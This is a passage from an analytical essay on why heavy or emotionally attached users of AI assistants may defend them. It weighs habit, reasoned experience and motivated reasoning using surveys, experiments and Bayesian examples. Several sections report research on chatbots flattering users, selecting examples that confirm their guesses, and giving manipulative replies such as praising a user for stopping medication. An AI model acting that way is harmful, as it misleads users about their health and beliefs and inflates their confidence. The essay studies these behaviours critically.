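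Blanchard and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people chose a car using either a chatbot-style search tool or a traditional one. Participants found the chatbot-style tool more satisfying even when it led them to less accurate decisions. Someone could easily become a contented regular user this way without feeling any affection for the tool or learning that it had misled them.

Knowing more about AI may not help users notice that they have stopped checking. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study in which ChatGPT users who knew more about AI overestimated their own performance by more than novices did.

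### Whether warmth changes how much people check

The experiment in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) comes closest to separating habit from affection. The researchers gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, such as which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and half of the answers were wrong. Some participants saw a neutral chatbot, and the others saw a warm one that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Everyone could search the web, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

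Most people either always checked the chatbot's answers or never did. Ordinary websites were consulted by 82 participants for all six questions and by 63 for none. People checked wrong answers about as often as right ones. Those who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to check. These results fit the idea that checking is a habit people already have when they consult a chatbot.

It is less clear that heavy use creates the habit. People who used chatbots more often trusted them more (a correlation of 0.33), but they also knew more about them (0.41), and knowledgeable participants did better when the chatbot was wrong. Heavy use might therefore make people both less careful and better at handling a chatbot's errors. Yazan and colleagues did not test whether frequent users checked less.

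Checking also did not help much. Participants who visited more ordinary websites were no more accurate, even when the chatbot had given them a wrong answer. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions on which online sources conflict, so checking may well work better for most everyday questions, but users who check will still miss some errors.

The chatbot's warmth had no significant effect on whether people checked its answers, as the habit account predicts, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people agreed with it were about twice as high if it was warm, though the true figure could be anywhere from slightly higher to nearly four times as high. Across right and wrong answers together, warmth had no statistically significant effect on agreement. If the effect on wrong answers is real, warmth makes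 people more willing to accept an answer without making them less likely to check it, which habit alone doesn't explain.

A few emojis over six questions are also very different from a bond like Dana's with her companion. To test the habit account properly, researchers would have to compare people who are fond of their assistant with people who use it just as much but are indifferent to it. Fond users probably use their assistants more, and might check less for that reason alone.

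If the habit account is right, fond and indifferent heavy users will miss equally many errors. They will also be equally likely to ignore a general warning, partly because people stop noticing a banner they see every day. When someone shows them a specific mistake, they will be equally likely to change their minds. If the fond users still defend the answer and the indifferent ones don't, attachment has an effect that habit can't explain. None of the experiments described here measured how attached people were to an assistant they already used, so they don't test this prediction.

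Even if this view is correct, habit would explain why people fail to criticise an assistant better than it would explain why they fight for it. Someone who has only stopped checking GPT-4o's answers could just as easily stop checking GPT-5's, and would have no reason to grieve over the change.

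## The view that loyal users are judging reasonably from experience

People also defend things that are good for them. On the fourth account, loyal users defend their assistant because they have seen it work well, and one more report of failure adds little to what they already know. They may be wrong about the assistant, but they are reasoning well. To change their minds, a critic needs better evidence about the assistant rather than a theory about their psychology.

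Dana, for example, has spent 400 hours talking to her companion chatbot. A columnist who tried it for an afternoon calls it a substitute for a life. Dana knows that she sees her friends as often as before and that she used to watch television during the hours she now spends talking to it, so she knows far more than the columnist about what the chatbot replaced. She could easily be mistaken about whether it has made her happier, since other things in her life have changed too.

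### Benefits that reports of harm leave out

Court cases, news stories and safety tests record what goes wrong with AI assistants. People who spend a pleasant evening talking to one have no reason to sue, so someone who relied on these sources alone would see only the harms of using an assistant.

GPT-4o's readiness to follow users' emotions may have made it dangerous for a few people and much better company than its replacement for everyone else. If so, most of its users were better off with it, and they were justifiably angry when OpenAI took it away because of a harm they were unlikely to suffer. Other protesters may have been angry because the model had misled them, and the strength of a protester's anger doesn't show which group they belonged to.

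OpenAI could have been right to retire the model even if these users were right to want it. A 1 in 100,000 risk of serious harm might be worth taking for an adult who gets a lot out of a chatbot. If all of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million users took the same risk, about 8,000 of them would be seriously harmed.

Some people accept even a manipulative chatbot because of what it gives them. For *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 about 11 imagined conversations. Each conversation had two possible replies, one neutral and one with a manipulative feature such as flattery, product placement or a false claim to be a licensed counsellor. The researchers asked whether either reply seemed manipulative, explained the feature to anyone who had seen nothing wrong, and then asked which reply the participant preferred.

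Participants preferred the manipulative reply in 57 of the 310 comparisons (18.4%) where they recognised the manipulation. One wanted a flattering estimate of her IQ although she "didn't entirely believe" it. Another said that flattery was "manipulating you, just not in a bad way." Participants were most accepting of a reply that summarised a paywalled article, which 10 of 19 preferred. Only one of 31 preferred the reply that pushed products. So they tended to accept manipulation when they got something for it, as one would expect if they were weighing its benefits and drawbacks.

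These figures are rough. Shi and colleagues give inconsistent totals for how many people recognised some of the features, possibly because some participants recognised them only after the explanation. Choosing between two replies on a slide also had no consequences for participants.

The argument from benefit is limited because users can't weigh harms they don't know about. In one of the conversations, the chatbot praised a user for stopping their medication. A participant found this "heart-warming" until she read the neutral reply, which advised seeing a doctor, and wondered, "what if what I'm doing is wrong?" Outside a study, she would have seen only the first reply.

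### What a clean record shows about everyday errors

Bayes' rule gives the standard account of how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how much more probable one hypothesis seems than another before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are the same comparison afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence would be if the first hypothesis were true than if the second were.

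Marcus, the teacher who persuaded his school to adopt an AI assistant, has carefully checked 50 of its answers and found no mistakes. If the assistant gets 1% of answers wrong, the chance that all 50 would be right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. If it gets 10% wrong, the chance is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 117 to 1 in favour of the lower error rate.

Now he reads an article reporting that the assistant is wrong 10% of the time. Suppose the article is good enough that someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should now favour 10% by 20 to 1. Marcus should still favour 1%, by 117 to 20, or about 6 to 1. A colleague who has never used the assistant should believe the article. The two will disagree even though both have given the article the weight it deserves. They might both be right, if the 10% rate is for legal citations and Marcus asks about lesson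 plans.

This argument depends on Marcus noticing mistakes when he checks. Suppose he catches only one in five. A 10% error rate will then look like 2%, and a 1% rate will look like 0.2%. The chance of a clean run becomes about 36% if the true rate is 10% and 90% if it is 1%, so the likelihood ratio falls from 117 to about 2.5. The article then outweighs his experience by 8 to 1. If Marcus doesn't realise how much he misses, he will count the undetected errors as successes and feel as sure as before.

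People do seem to make this mistake. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes four experiments on how people respond to an adviser over repeated conversations. Participants adjusted their reliance to the quality of the advice only when the researchers told them the right answers. Without that feedback, a model that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right. An accurate adviser had an advantage only in interactive conversations where the participant was already confident of the true answer.

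Users learn the most about an assistant's reliability from experience when they know the subject or soon find out whether an answer was right. A programmer whose code either runs or crashes can learn a good deal about how often the assistant is wrong from 400 hours of use, but someone who spends those hours asking about the causes of the First World War may learn very little.

### Why being unharmed says little about rare harm

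The same rule gives a very different result for rare, severe harm. Suppose an assistant seriously harms either 1 user in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000 each year. Dana has used it for a year and has not been harmed. The chance of this was 99.999% at the lower rate and 99.9% at the higher one, a likelihood ratio of about 1.001 to 1. If she first thought the two rates equally likely, she should now put the chance of the lower one at 50.02%.

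Using the assistant more wouldn't give Dana much more evidence. Even if every conversation carried a separate risk of harm, at the same two rates, 1,000 conversations without harm would favour the lower rate by only 2.7 to 1. To have evidence as strong as Marcus's 50 answers, Dana would need to know that about 4,800 users had all avoided harm.

Her experience does tell her something about her own risk. Suppose that 1 user in 1,000 has a vulnerability that the assistant makes worse, and that 90% of them come to harm within a year. After a safe year, the chance that Dana is one of them falls to about 1 in 10,000. She therefore has decent grounds for saying that the assistant is safe for her, at least until a bereavement or an illness changes her situation, but hardly any for saying that it is safe for users in general. Defenders of a product often infer the second claim from the first.

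Reports of individual cases are also weak evidence about how common a harm is. Among 800 million users, a rate of one in 100,000 would mean 8,000 people harmed, and a rate of one in 1,000 would mean 800,000. Lawyers could find a dozen families to represent at either rate, so the GPT-4o lawsuits do little to distinguish between them. If the allegations are true, they show that such harm happens, but a user who already accepted a small risk can hear about them and reasonably keep using the assistant. To learn the rate, researchers would have to follow a large sample of users and count how many are harmed.

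A forum with thousands of contented members can't replace the 4,800 users Dana needs, because people who are seriously harmed tend to stop posting when they quit the product, fall ill or die. If every harmed user left, the remaining members would be equally contented at either rate, and Dana couldn't tell from their testimony which rate was true. Journalists have the opposite problem because they look for people who have been harmed.

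People nevertheless seem to take reassurance from safe experience. *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact* (Barron, Leider and Stack, 2008) reports five experiments comparing warnings that came before people started making risky choices with warnings that came after some safe experience. People with safe experience tended to carry on out of inertia despite the warning. When a harm is rare enough, good reasoning can't justify this, because a safe record is almost no reason to discount the warning.

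### Why unequal scepticism doesn't prove bias

The identity account relies on experiments in which people judge unwelcome evidence more harshly than welcome evidence. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that the usual designs often can't show that motivation causes the difference. In one design, researchers describe the same study to everyone but vary whether its conclusion suits the participant's politics. In the other, they vary whether the participant's own party or the opposing party endorses the same information.

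Each change alters more than one thing. A conclusion that suits people's politics usually also fits what they already believe, and they may trust their own party's judgement more. They could therefore respond differently even if they cared only about the truth.

An honest person can sometimes reasonably consider a test's result when judging its quality. Suppose Marcus thinks there is a 10% chance that his assistant is unreliable, while a sceptical colleague puts it at 90%. They hear that a test has found it unreliable. Neither can examine the test, but they agree that half of such tests are sound and give the right result, while the other half are worthless and equally likely to give either result.

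In 100 such situations, Marcus expects 5 findings that the assistant is unreliable from sound tests and 25 from worthless ones, so he should put the chance that this test is sound at 5 in 30, or 17%. His colleague expects 45 and 25, and so should put it at 64%. Both have followed Bayes' rule exactly, though someone watching might accuse Marcus of finding fault with bad news. Marcus should also now think there is a 25% chance that the assistant is unreliable, and he would have been resisting evidence only if he had not changed his estimate at all.

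The philosopher Daniel Williams (2023), in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, compares this to how scientists should be more sceptical of a study that contradicts a well-established result. He also points out that people find an argument more valid when they agree with its conclusion, even a neutral one such as "Roses are living things". *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* similarly argues that the evidence on global warming is equally consistent with people who want to be accurate but disagree about which sources are credible.

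This criticism applies to the research on gamers who attacked the methods of studies suggesting that games are harmful, since those gamers may have sincerely believed that games are harmless. It applies less to the self-affirmation experiments, because customers learned nothing about the brand from the affirmation exercise.

### How defenders of motivated reasoning reply

In *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, Ditto and colleagues (2019) answered an earlier version of the objection. They had combined 51 experiments in which people evaluated nearly identical information that either suited or challenged their politics. They pointed out that Bayes' rule specifies how to combine a prior belief with new evidence, but not how to work out the likelihood ratio. People who judge a study's quality only by whether it fits their beliefs will dismiss every unwelcome study, however good, and never learn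 anything.

Marcus can't tell whether the testers were competent or honest, so he may reasonably take their result into account when he guesses whether they were. But the assistant's score doesn't affect whether a dozen questions is enough for a fair test. If he complains about the dozen questions in a critical article and overlooks them in a favourable one, his prior belief is a poor justification for the difference.

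Kahan (2016) replies instead that motivated reasoning can look like reasoning from prior beliefs because identity shapes both. Marcus may doubt the article because he already thinks well of the assistant, but he may think well of it because he has staked his reputation on it. This is possible, but the experiments don't show where people's prior beliefs came from, an objection Williams makes to a similar argument.

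The best reply is to design experiments that rule out prior beliefs as an explanation. In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) asked roughly 1,000 Americans factual questions on subjects such as crime and gun laws. For each question, they gave a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true answer was either higher or lower than their number. The message came from a source that was either always right or always wrong, and they had to judge which.

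Since participants thought higher and lower were equally likely, the message gave them no information about its source. They still rated messages that suited their party as 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't. Thaler found the same pattern in a new sample a year later. Prior beliefs can't easily explain this result, so some motivated reasoning seems to exist, at least in politics.

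Researchers could run the same experiment on AI users by asking them to estimate how often their assistant makes mistakes, then telling them that the true figure is higher or lower. If loyal users were more likely to believe "lower" than "higher", their experience with the assistant would not explain the difference.

Prior beliefs and preferences can also influence the same judgment. *Of preferences and priors* describes four studies with 4,010 participants, some of whom rated the quality of a politically relevant study before they knew its results. Compared with these blind ratings, the ratings of people who knew the results were biased separately by what they already believed and by what they wanted to be true.

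Motivated reasoning may depend less on having a loyalty than on arguing for it. Rational people should end up with the same belief whatever order they receive information in, and Little and Nunnari (2025) used this to test for motivated reasoning in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* In their first experiment, people read reasons for and against real American ballot proposals, and learned which party tended to support each one either before or after reading them. The order made no detectable difference.

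In the second experiment, participants had to argue for or against a proposal, and this time it mattered whether they learned their side before or after reading the information. When they learned it afterwards, those arguing in favour were about 7% more likely than those arguing against to say they would vote for the proposal. The difference was nearly 12% when they knew their side from the start. By analogy, someone who spends every evening defending Claude on Reddit may judge evidence about it less fairly than an equally fond user who never argues about it. The same may be true of people who spend their evenings attacking it.

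### How an agreeable assistant can mislead a rational user

Even unbiased users can go wrong if an assistant selects evidence to suit them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows this mathematically, using a model in which a user tells a chatbot what they suspect and receives an example in reply. If the chatbot is unbiased, it draws examples from the world as it is, and the user approaches the truth over many examples. A sycophantic chatbot draws them from the world as it would be if the user were right. Users who don't realise this treat the examples as independent evidence and become more confident, although the examples only reflect what they had already suggested.

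Suppose 1,000 people each think there is a 50% chance that a supplement helps with sleep. If it does, 80% of the people who take it report sleeping better, and if it doesn't, 20% do. Half of the 1,000 suggest to a chatbot that it works, and the other half suggest that it doesn't. The chatbot gives each of them a report from one person who took the supplement, drawn as if their suggestion were true.

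People who suggested that the supplement works have an 80% chance of receiving a favourable report, which should raise their confidence to 80%, and a 20% chance of an unfavourable one, which should lower it to 20%. On average, their confidence in their own suggestion rises from 50% to 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The same happens to those who suggested the opposite. Across all 1,000 people, average confidence that the supplement works is still 50%. After ten such reports, most people on each side would be more than 99% sure, but the group as a whole would be no closer to the truth.

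Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a well-known puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them. The rule was that all three must be even, though a natural guess is that the numbers go up by two. After each guess, an OpenAI model offered another set of numbers. In each of three rounds, participants rated their confidence.

When the model showed random sets of even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule, compared with 5.9% when it behaved as usual. Yet confidence rose by 5 points out of 100 among participants who used the ordinary model and fell by 57 points among those who saw random sets. The ordinary model's results closely resembled those of a version instructed to confirm each guess. An assistant can therefore mislead people without stating anything false, by leaving out the examples that would have surprised them.

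The puzzle is abstract and participants had little at stake, so the effect may be larger or smaller when people discuss their health or their marriage. Also, 16% of participants dropped out before the final confidence rating when the sets were random, compared with 2% when the model confirmed their guesses, which could distort the comparison of confidence.

Knowing that chatbots flatter may not be enough to protect users. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated idealised users who reasoned perfectly. These users could still become dangerously confident of outlandish beliefs, even when they knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic. Preventing the chatbot from making false claims did not remove the danger either. These results come from a mathematical model, and real people may be more stubborn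 or may get bored and end the conversation.

If an assistant selects evidence in this way, a loyal user's record of good conversations is less informative than it looks. Users could correct for this, even if they remained just as biased, by asking for the strongest evidence against their idea or by asking someone who doesn't know what they think.

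## Whether heavy and attached users are less critical: what surveys show

All four explanations predict that people who use an assistant heavily, or feel attached to it, will speak better of it than other people do. A survey that finds this pattern can show how strong it is and whether the same people also fail to notice particular faults, but it can't show which explanation is right.

### How common heavy use and attachment are

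*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February 2026. About half (49%) used chatbots, and 24% used them daily. One in ten used them for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Many users were lukewarm, with 36% enjoying chatbots a great deal or a fair amount and 25% enjoying them little or not at all.

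Estimates of how many people feel attached depend on the question. Verasight's *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot* reports that 6% of 1,000 US adults surveyed in November 2025 said they had at some point felt "an emotional or romantic connection" with a chatbot. In Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), 36% of "AI companion users" surveyed in May 2026 agreed, some only "somewhat", that they felt emotionally connected to at least one AI tool. These users make up 27% of adult internet users, so the figure amounts to about 10% of that wider group. The survey defined companion users broadly, including anyone who had used a chatbot to amuse themselves.

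Using AI for companionship is more common among the young. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% of whom had used AI as a companion. In most countries, these users were more likely to rate the quality of the companionship as medium than as either high or low. Many people who use a chatbot for company therefore seem to lack a strong attachment that might make them defend it.

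### Why heavy use by a group does not imply loyalty

In the Pew survey, adults under 30 were the age group most likely to use chatbots (66%, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over). They were also more likely than the oldest group to expect AI to be bad for them personally and to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years (48%, compared with 35%, for society). One might expect the opposite if using chatbots made people uncritical. The gap on society is partly because more of the older group were unsure (21%, compared with 8%), but only about 15% of each group expected a positive effect.

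Asian Americans, by contrast, were the racial or ethnic group in the survey most likely to use chatbots (70%), and the only one in which more people expected AI to benefit them personally than to harm them (41% against 20%).

Neither comparison shows how a person's chatbot use relates to their opinion of AI. Suppose 40% of chatbot users under 30 expect AI to harm society, compared with 64% of non-users their age, and that the figures for people over 65 are 20% and 39%. Users would then be more positive than non-users in both age groups, but the totals could still be 48% for the younger group and 35% for the older one, as Pew found. Young people could be more negative for reasons unrelated to their chatbot use, such as worry about finding a job.

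### Trust rises with use, but so do complaints of flattery

Surveys that compare individuals find that heavier users trust AI more. The research organisation NORC polled 1,090 US adults in November 2025 for its *AI Adoption Report* (2026). Among people who used AI daily in their personal lives, 80% reported some or a lot of trust in information from it, compared with 73% of weekly users, 56% of occasional users and 20% of people who never used it.

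Most of this trust is mild. Only 5% of all adults said they had "a lot" of trust, while 21% were daily users. Even if everyone with a lot of trust used AI daily, they would make up only about a quarter of daily users. So at least half of daily users have just "some" trust, and they may still check anything important. Two thirds of daily users expected AI to make society better over the next 20 years, but 31% expected it to make society worse.

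The detailed tables for the Elon University survey (Rainie and Husser, 2026) cover attachment and complaints as well as trust. All 1,000 respondents had used AI for some social or emotional purpose, including entertainment.

| Share of each group who... | Use AI a few times a year | Use AI a few times a month or week | Use AI daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| trust its information and advice completely or quite a lot | 11% | 38% | 66% |
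| trust completely or quite a lot that their conversations are private | 8% | 24% | 47% |
| feel emotionally connected to at least one AI tool | 14% | 29% | 50% |
| would miss talking to AI about personal matters "a lot" | 6% | 14% | 44% |
| say AI sometimes agrees with them too much | 23% | 34% | 39% |
| regularly use only one chatbot | 75% | 58% | 40% |

Daily users are much more trusting of AI and attached to it than less frequent users, yet they are no less likely to complain of flattery, and seem more likely to. The gap between the two heavier-using groups is small enough to be due to chance, and the lightest group has only about 80 people. But the figures don't support the idea that people stop noticing flattery as they use AI more.

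This comparison makes daily users look somewhat more alert to flattery than they are, because the question was whether AI *ever* seems to agree too much. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day has far more opportunities to notice flattery than someone who talks to it twice a year. If both groups were equally alert, daily users would be expected to report it much more often. Perhaps most of the 61% of daily users who did not report flattery had missed it, or perhaps they mostly ask about things like recipes and spreadsheets, where there is little opportunity for it.

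The survey also can't show whether attached users overlook flattery, because Rainie and Husser split the answers by frequency of use, not by attachment. Half of daily users feel emotionally connected to an AI tool, and 39% say AI agrees with them too much. These two groups might not overlap at all, or everyone who noticed the flattery might also feel connected.

The figures on privacy are harder to explain as reasonable learning from experience. People who follow a chatbot's advice every day may find out whether it is any good, but they will rarely find out who can read their conversations. Yet trust in privacy and trust in the advice both rise steeply with use. If experience were the whole explanation, trust in the advice should rise much more. Daily users may be extending their good opinion of the advice to privacy, about which they have almost no evidence. Or people who doubt that their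 chats are private may use chatbots less.

Most daily users regularly use two or more chatbots, so they are less exclusive than one would expect of loyal customers. They also show some concern about their own habits. About 27% had used AI to assess whether their use of it was healthy or dependent, compared with 6% of the lightest users, though such an assessment is unreliable if the chatbot tends to agree with its users.

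### Views of AI and views of one's own assistant

Many surveys ask about "AI", which may make respondents think of job losses, fake videos or a company's chief executive. A loyal user's opinion of one assistant may be quite different. One respondent quoted by Elon University calls ChatGPT "Bestie" and considers it a friend, but has "some fears of what AI will do". This person could give a critical answer to a question about AI's effect on society. Another respondent, who regards AI as a tool, wrote, "I would drop the AI tool I use now for a better one." This person could be optimistic about AI and have no loyalty to any product.

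The survey as a whole shows the same contrast. About 77% of respondents said they often or sometimes felt better after talking to AI, and only 16% said they often or sometimes felt worse. Yet 57% thought AI would probably or definitely increase isolation and loneliness. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026) describes a Pew survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. More of them said that chatbots hurt people who use them for social and mental health support than said that they help.

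These answers are compatible. Most users could benefit while a minority become isolated, and the Pew survey included many people who had never used a chatbot. Some users may also be wrong to think they are exceptions, but an opinion survey can't show which ones.

In a survey by Gottfried and colleagues, most chatbot users reported little effect on their personal lives. About 74% said chatbots neither helped nor hurt their happiness. 13% said chatbots helped their relationships with other people, and 15% said chatbots hurt them. Users were much more positive about productivity, which 61% said chatbots helped and 9% said they hurt. So users as a whole don't credit chatbots with every possible benefit, and some report harm in their own lives.

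### Attachment, trust and perceived risk

In *Seeking With Sentiment*, Zhang and Sreepada (2026) measured each respondent's attachment, trust and perceived risk. They surveyed 900 US adults in July and August 2025, all of whom used generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other media) at least twice a week. Respondents rated their attachment on four seven-point scales, for example from "no emotional bond" to "strong emotional bond". The average was 2.73, well below the midpoint of 4, so even regular users mostly felt little attachment. Average trust was higher, at 4.42 out of 7.

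People who were one standard deviation more attached to AI trusted it 0.26 standard deviations more, or about a third of a point on the seven-point scale. This estimate accounts for demographics, knowledge of AI, perceived risk and how often people used AI to find information. The difference was about twice as large when the researchers accounted only for demographics. Which estimate is better depends on whether attachment makes people use AI more and therefore trust it more. If it does, accounting for use removes part of attachment's effect.

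Zhang and Sreepada found that attachment was more strongly linked to trust among people who saw AI as riskier. Each extra point of attachment went with 0.42 points more trust among people whose perceived risk was one standard deviation above average, and 0.29 points more among those one standard deviation below. They had expected the opposite, reasoning that worried people would rely less on their feelings.

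Attachment has a stronger link with trust among people who see high risk, which also means that perceived risk lowers trust less among attached people. This is called moderation. On the study's figures, people who score 5 for attachment trust AI about 1.2 points more than people who score 1 if both see low risk, and about 1.7 points more if both see high risk. If people who score 1 rate their trust at 4.2 when they see low risk and 3.4 when they see high risk (invented numbers that fit the study's averages), people who score 5 would rate theirs at about 5.4 and 5.1. Trust would then be 0.8 points lower under high risk for the unattached group, but only about 0.3 points lower for the attached group.

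| | Trust when perceived risk is low | Trust when perceived risk is high | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment of 1 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| Attachment of 5 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 0.3 |

Zhang and Sreepada suggest that a strong attachment may override people's assessment of risk. If so, Dana could list everything wrong with chatbots and still believe hers, because her belief would no longer depend on how risky she thinks they are.

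But the same figures would appear if people who see little risk already trust AI, whatever they feel about it, and so have less room to trust it more. Attachment would then raise trust most among worried people because they start from a lower level, not because it protects their trust from their worries. Average trust was far enough below 7 that most people could have given a higher rating, but someone who already thinks AI gives decent answers may see no reason to think better of it out of fondness. The survey results fit both explanations.

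The result is also less alarming than it sounds because the questions about risk included whether people could abuse AI to spread disinformation, whether its training data threatens privacy, and whether it is dangerous to let everyone use it. Someone can agree with all three and still reasonably trust a chatbot's account of photosynthesis. The attached users who saw high risk may have been worried about what other people would do with AI. Zhang and Sreepada also asked about attachment to and trust in generative AI as a whole, so the study provides little evidence about how people judge the faults of a particular assistant.

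As in the Toyota survey, a habit of rating everything highly may have strengthened the link among those who saw high risk. Zhang and Sreepada removed respondents who gave the same answer throughout, but this would catch only the most obvious cases.

The link between attachment and trust was somewhat weaker among people who knew more about AI (0.27 points of trust per point of attachment, compared with 0.35 among those who knew less). But people who knew more also trusted AI more overall, and their attachment was more strongly linked to seeking health and political information from it. Teaching people about AI might therefore make their trust depend less on attachment without making them use it less.

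### Who stays and who leaves

NORC concludes from its figures that trust and use reinforce each other, and that familiarity appears to build confidence. That may be true, but the same pattern would appear if familiarity had no effect on confidence.

Suppose 1,000 people try an assistant. It works well for 600 of them and badly for 400, and all of them judge it accurately. A year later, 540 of the satisfied people still use it, along with 100 of the disappointed ones, who perhaps need it for work. About 84% of the remaining users think well of it, compared with 17% of those who left. A survey would find users far less critical than former users because most of the disappointed people had left, even though nobody had ignored any evidence.

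Distrust also keeps some people from starting. In the Pew survey, 45% of those who didn't use chatbots said a major reason was that they didn't trust them to give accurate information. Comparing users with non-users therefore partly means comparing people who trusted chatbots enough to use them with people who didn't. Some disappointed users seem to stay, since a quarter of users get little or no enjoyment from chatbots. But enough people probably leave, or never start, to account for some of the gap in trust.

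Zhang and Sreepada surveyed only people who still used AI at least twice a week, so they missed anyone who had become attached to a chatbot, caught it in a serious error and given it up. Those people would show that attachment doesn't prevent users from responding to evidence.

Even among users who stay, it is unclear whether attachment leads to trust or trust leads to attachment. Dana might trust her companion because she is attached to it, or she might have begun to confide in it only after it gave her sound advice. Zhang and Sreepada calculated that trust accounted for about 45% of the link between attachment and seeking information from AI, but their calculation assumes that attachment comes first and can't test this. The researchers acknowledge that frequent use may produce attachment.

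Loneliness might also make people both more attached to a chatbot and less critical of it. A lonely person might grow fond of a chatbot and have nobody else to ask for a second opinion. An anxious attachment style could have a similar effect. The Gallup researchers found that young people who used AI as a companion were lonelier, but could not tell whether loneliness had led them to AI, AI had affected their social lives, or other circumstances explained the link.

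Zhang and Sreepada found that the gap in trust between attached and unattached users was wider among those who saw high risk. People leaving does not so easily explain this. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous presumably needs a reason to keep using it, such as trusting its answers or being fond of it. If either reason is enough, worried people who feel no attachment will mostly stay only if they trust it, which should narrow the gap. This kind of selection is a good reason to doubt that attachment makes people trusting in general, but a weaker objection to the idea that it protects their trust when they are worried.

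## Whether attached users forgive the errors they see

Surveys record what people think of an assistant in general, so they can't show how someone reacts when it fails in front of them. Suppose Dana's companion chatbot forgets that her mother is ill. Dana saw the error herself, so she can't dismiss it as a journalist's exaggeration. But she still has to decide what the error shows about the chatbot, and her fondness for the chatbot might affect what she decides.

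A user who forgives an assistant for forgetting something is resisting evidence only if she still expects it to remember. But she could stop being annoyed and, from then on, remind it of anything important.

### How much errors put people off in general

People rely on an AI tool less after they see it fail. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. One, three or five of the attempts failed, depending on the participant's group. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with their own prompts, and earned $0.50 if it succeeded. The bidding rules gave them a reason to bid exactly what they thought using the tool was worth.

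The average bid was $0.27 among people who had seen one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Bids were about the same whether the tool had failed on simple or complicated diagrams. The decline was gradual, unlike in the experiments on algorithm aversion, where people had to accept or reject a model outright.

If participants had expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen, and cared only about their average winnings, the three groups would have bid $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. Seeing five errors instead of one would then have lowered bids by 20 cents, but it lowered them by only 6. This may not be an underreaction, because ten diagrams are a small sample and success also depended on how well participants wrote their own prompts. All three groups also bid less than these amounts, so they did not trust the tool too much.

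Anthis and colleagues did not measure whether anyone was attached to an AI. If attachment makes users more forgiving of an assistant's errors, attached users' reliance should fall less steeply than this when they see the same failures.

### An investment adviser that talks like a friend

An experiment in Shanghai comes closest to testing whether attached users forgive the errors they see. Mou, Ye and Ma (2026), in *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots*, had 132 students play an investment game with a chatbot called Tobi. In each of seven rounds, a student had 100 virtual coins and decided how many to let Tobi invest in digital artworks. The researchers had arranged for the investments to lose money in rounds 4 and 6 and make money in the others. After each result, students rated their trust in Tobi from 0 to 10.

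Tobi chatted casually with about half of the students and called them "friend". It was deferential to the others and called them "Master". A research assistant in a nearby room secretly wrote its messages to both groups from a script.

Students invested more with the friendly Tobi than with the deferential one from the start (76 coins versus 66 in the first round, and 82 versus 69 in the second), but did not report trusting it more. After the first loss, stated trust fell by 1.53 points among students with the friendly Tobi and by 2.58 points among those with the deferential one, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Mou and colleagues had expected trust to fall more with the friendly Tobi, because a failure by a friend might feel like a betrayal.

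The amounts invested don't show the same cushioning. Across both groups, the average investment fell from 76 coins in round 4 to 71 in round 5, then recovered to 74 in round 6. Neither the fall nor the recovery differed significantly between the groups. Stated trust averaged 8.2 before the first loss, 6.2 after it, and 7.3 once the next investment succeeded, and this recovery didn't differ significantly between the groups either. Mou and colleagues conclude that the friendly chatbot was better at repairing trust, but their own tests don't support this. The study was too small to rule out a modest difference.

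After the second loss, average trust fell to 5.5, its lowest in the game. Yet in the final round students invested 79 coins, more than they had before the first loss. Mou and colleagues suggest that students bet everything because the game was about to end. Anyone who looked only at the investments would have thought the students had completely forgiven Tobi.

It is also unclear which group judged Tobi better. By the end of round 4, its investments had made money three times and lost money once. If each gain and loss was 30%, as in the published sample messages, the average return was 15% per round. A student who wanted to win the most coins had good reason to keep investing, so the students who lost less trust may have been more reasonable. But four rounds are weak evidence of an adviser's skill, and an artwork can lose value even when the advice to buy it was good. The game had no correct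 level of trust to compare either group against.

The students' bond with Tobi was also weak, since they met it only once and the experiment varied only how it spoke to them. Someone who has confided in a chatbot for a year might react more strongly or quite differently. There was also no neutral version of Tobi, so the friendly manner may not have helped. Perhaps people are just more irritated when they lose money on the advice of an assistant that calls them "Master".

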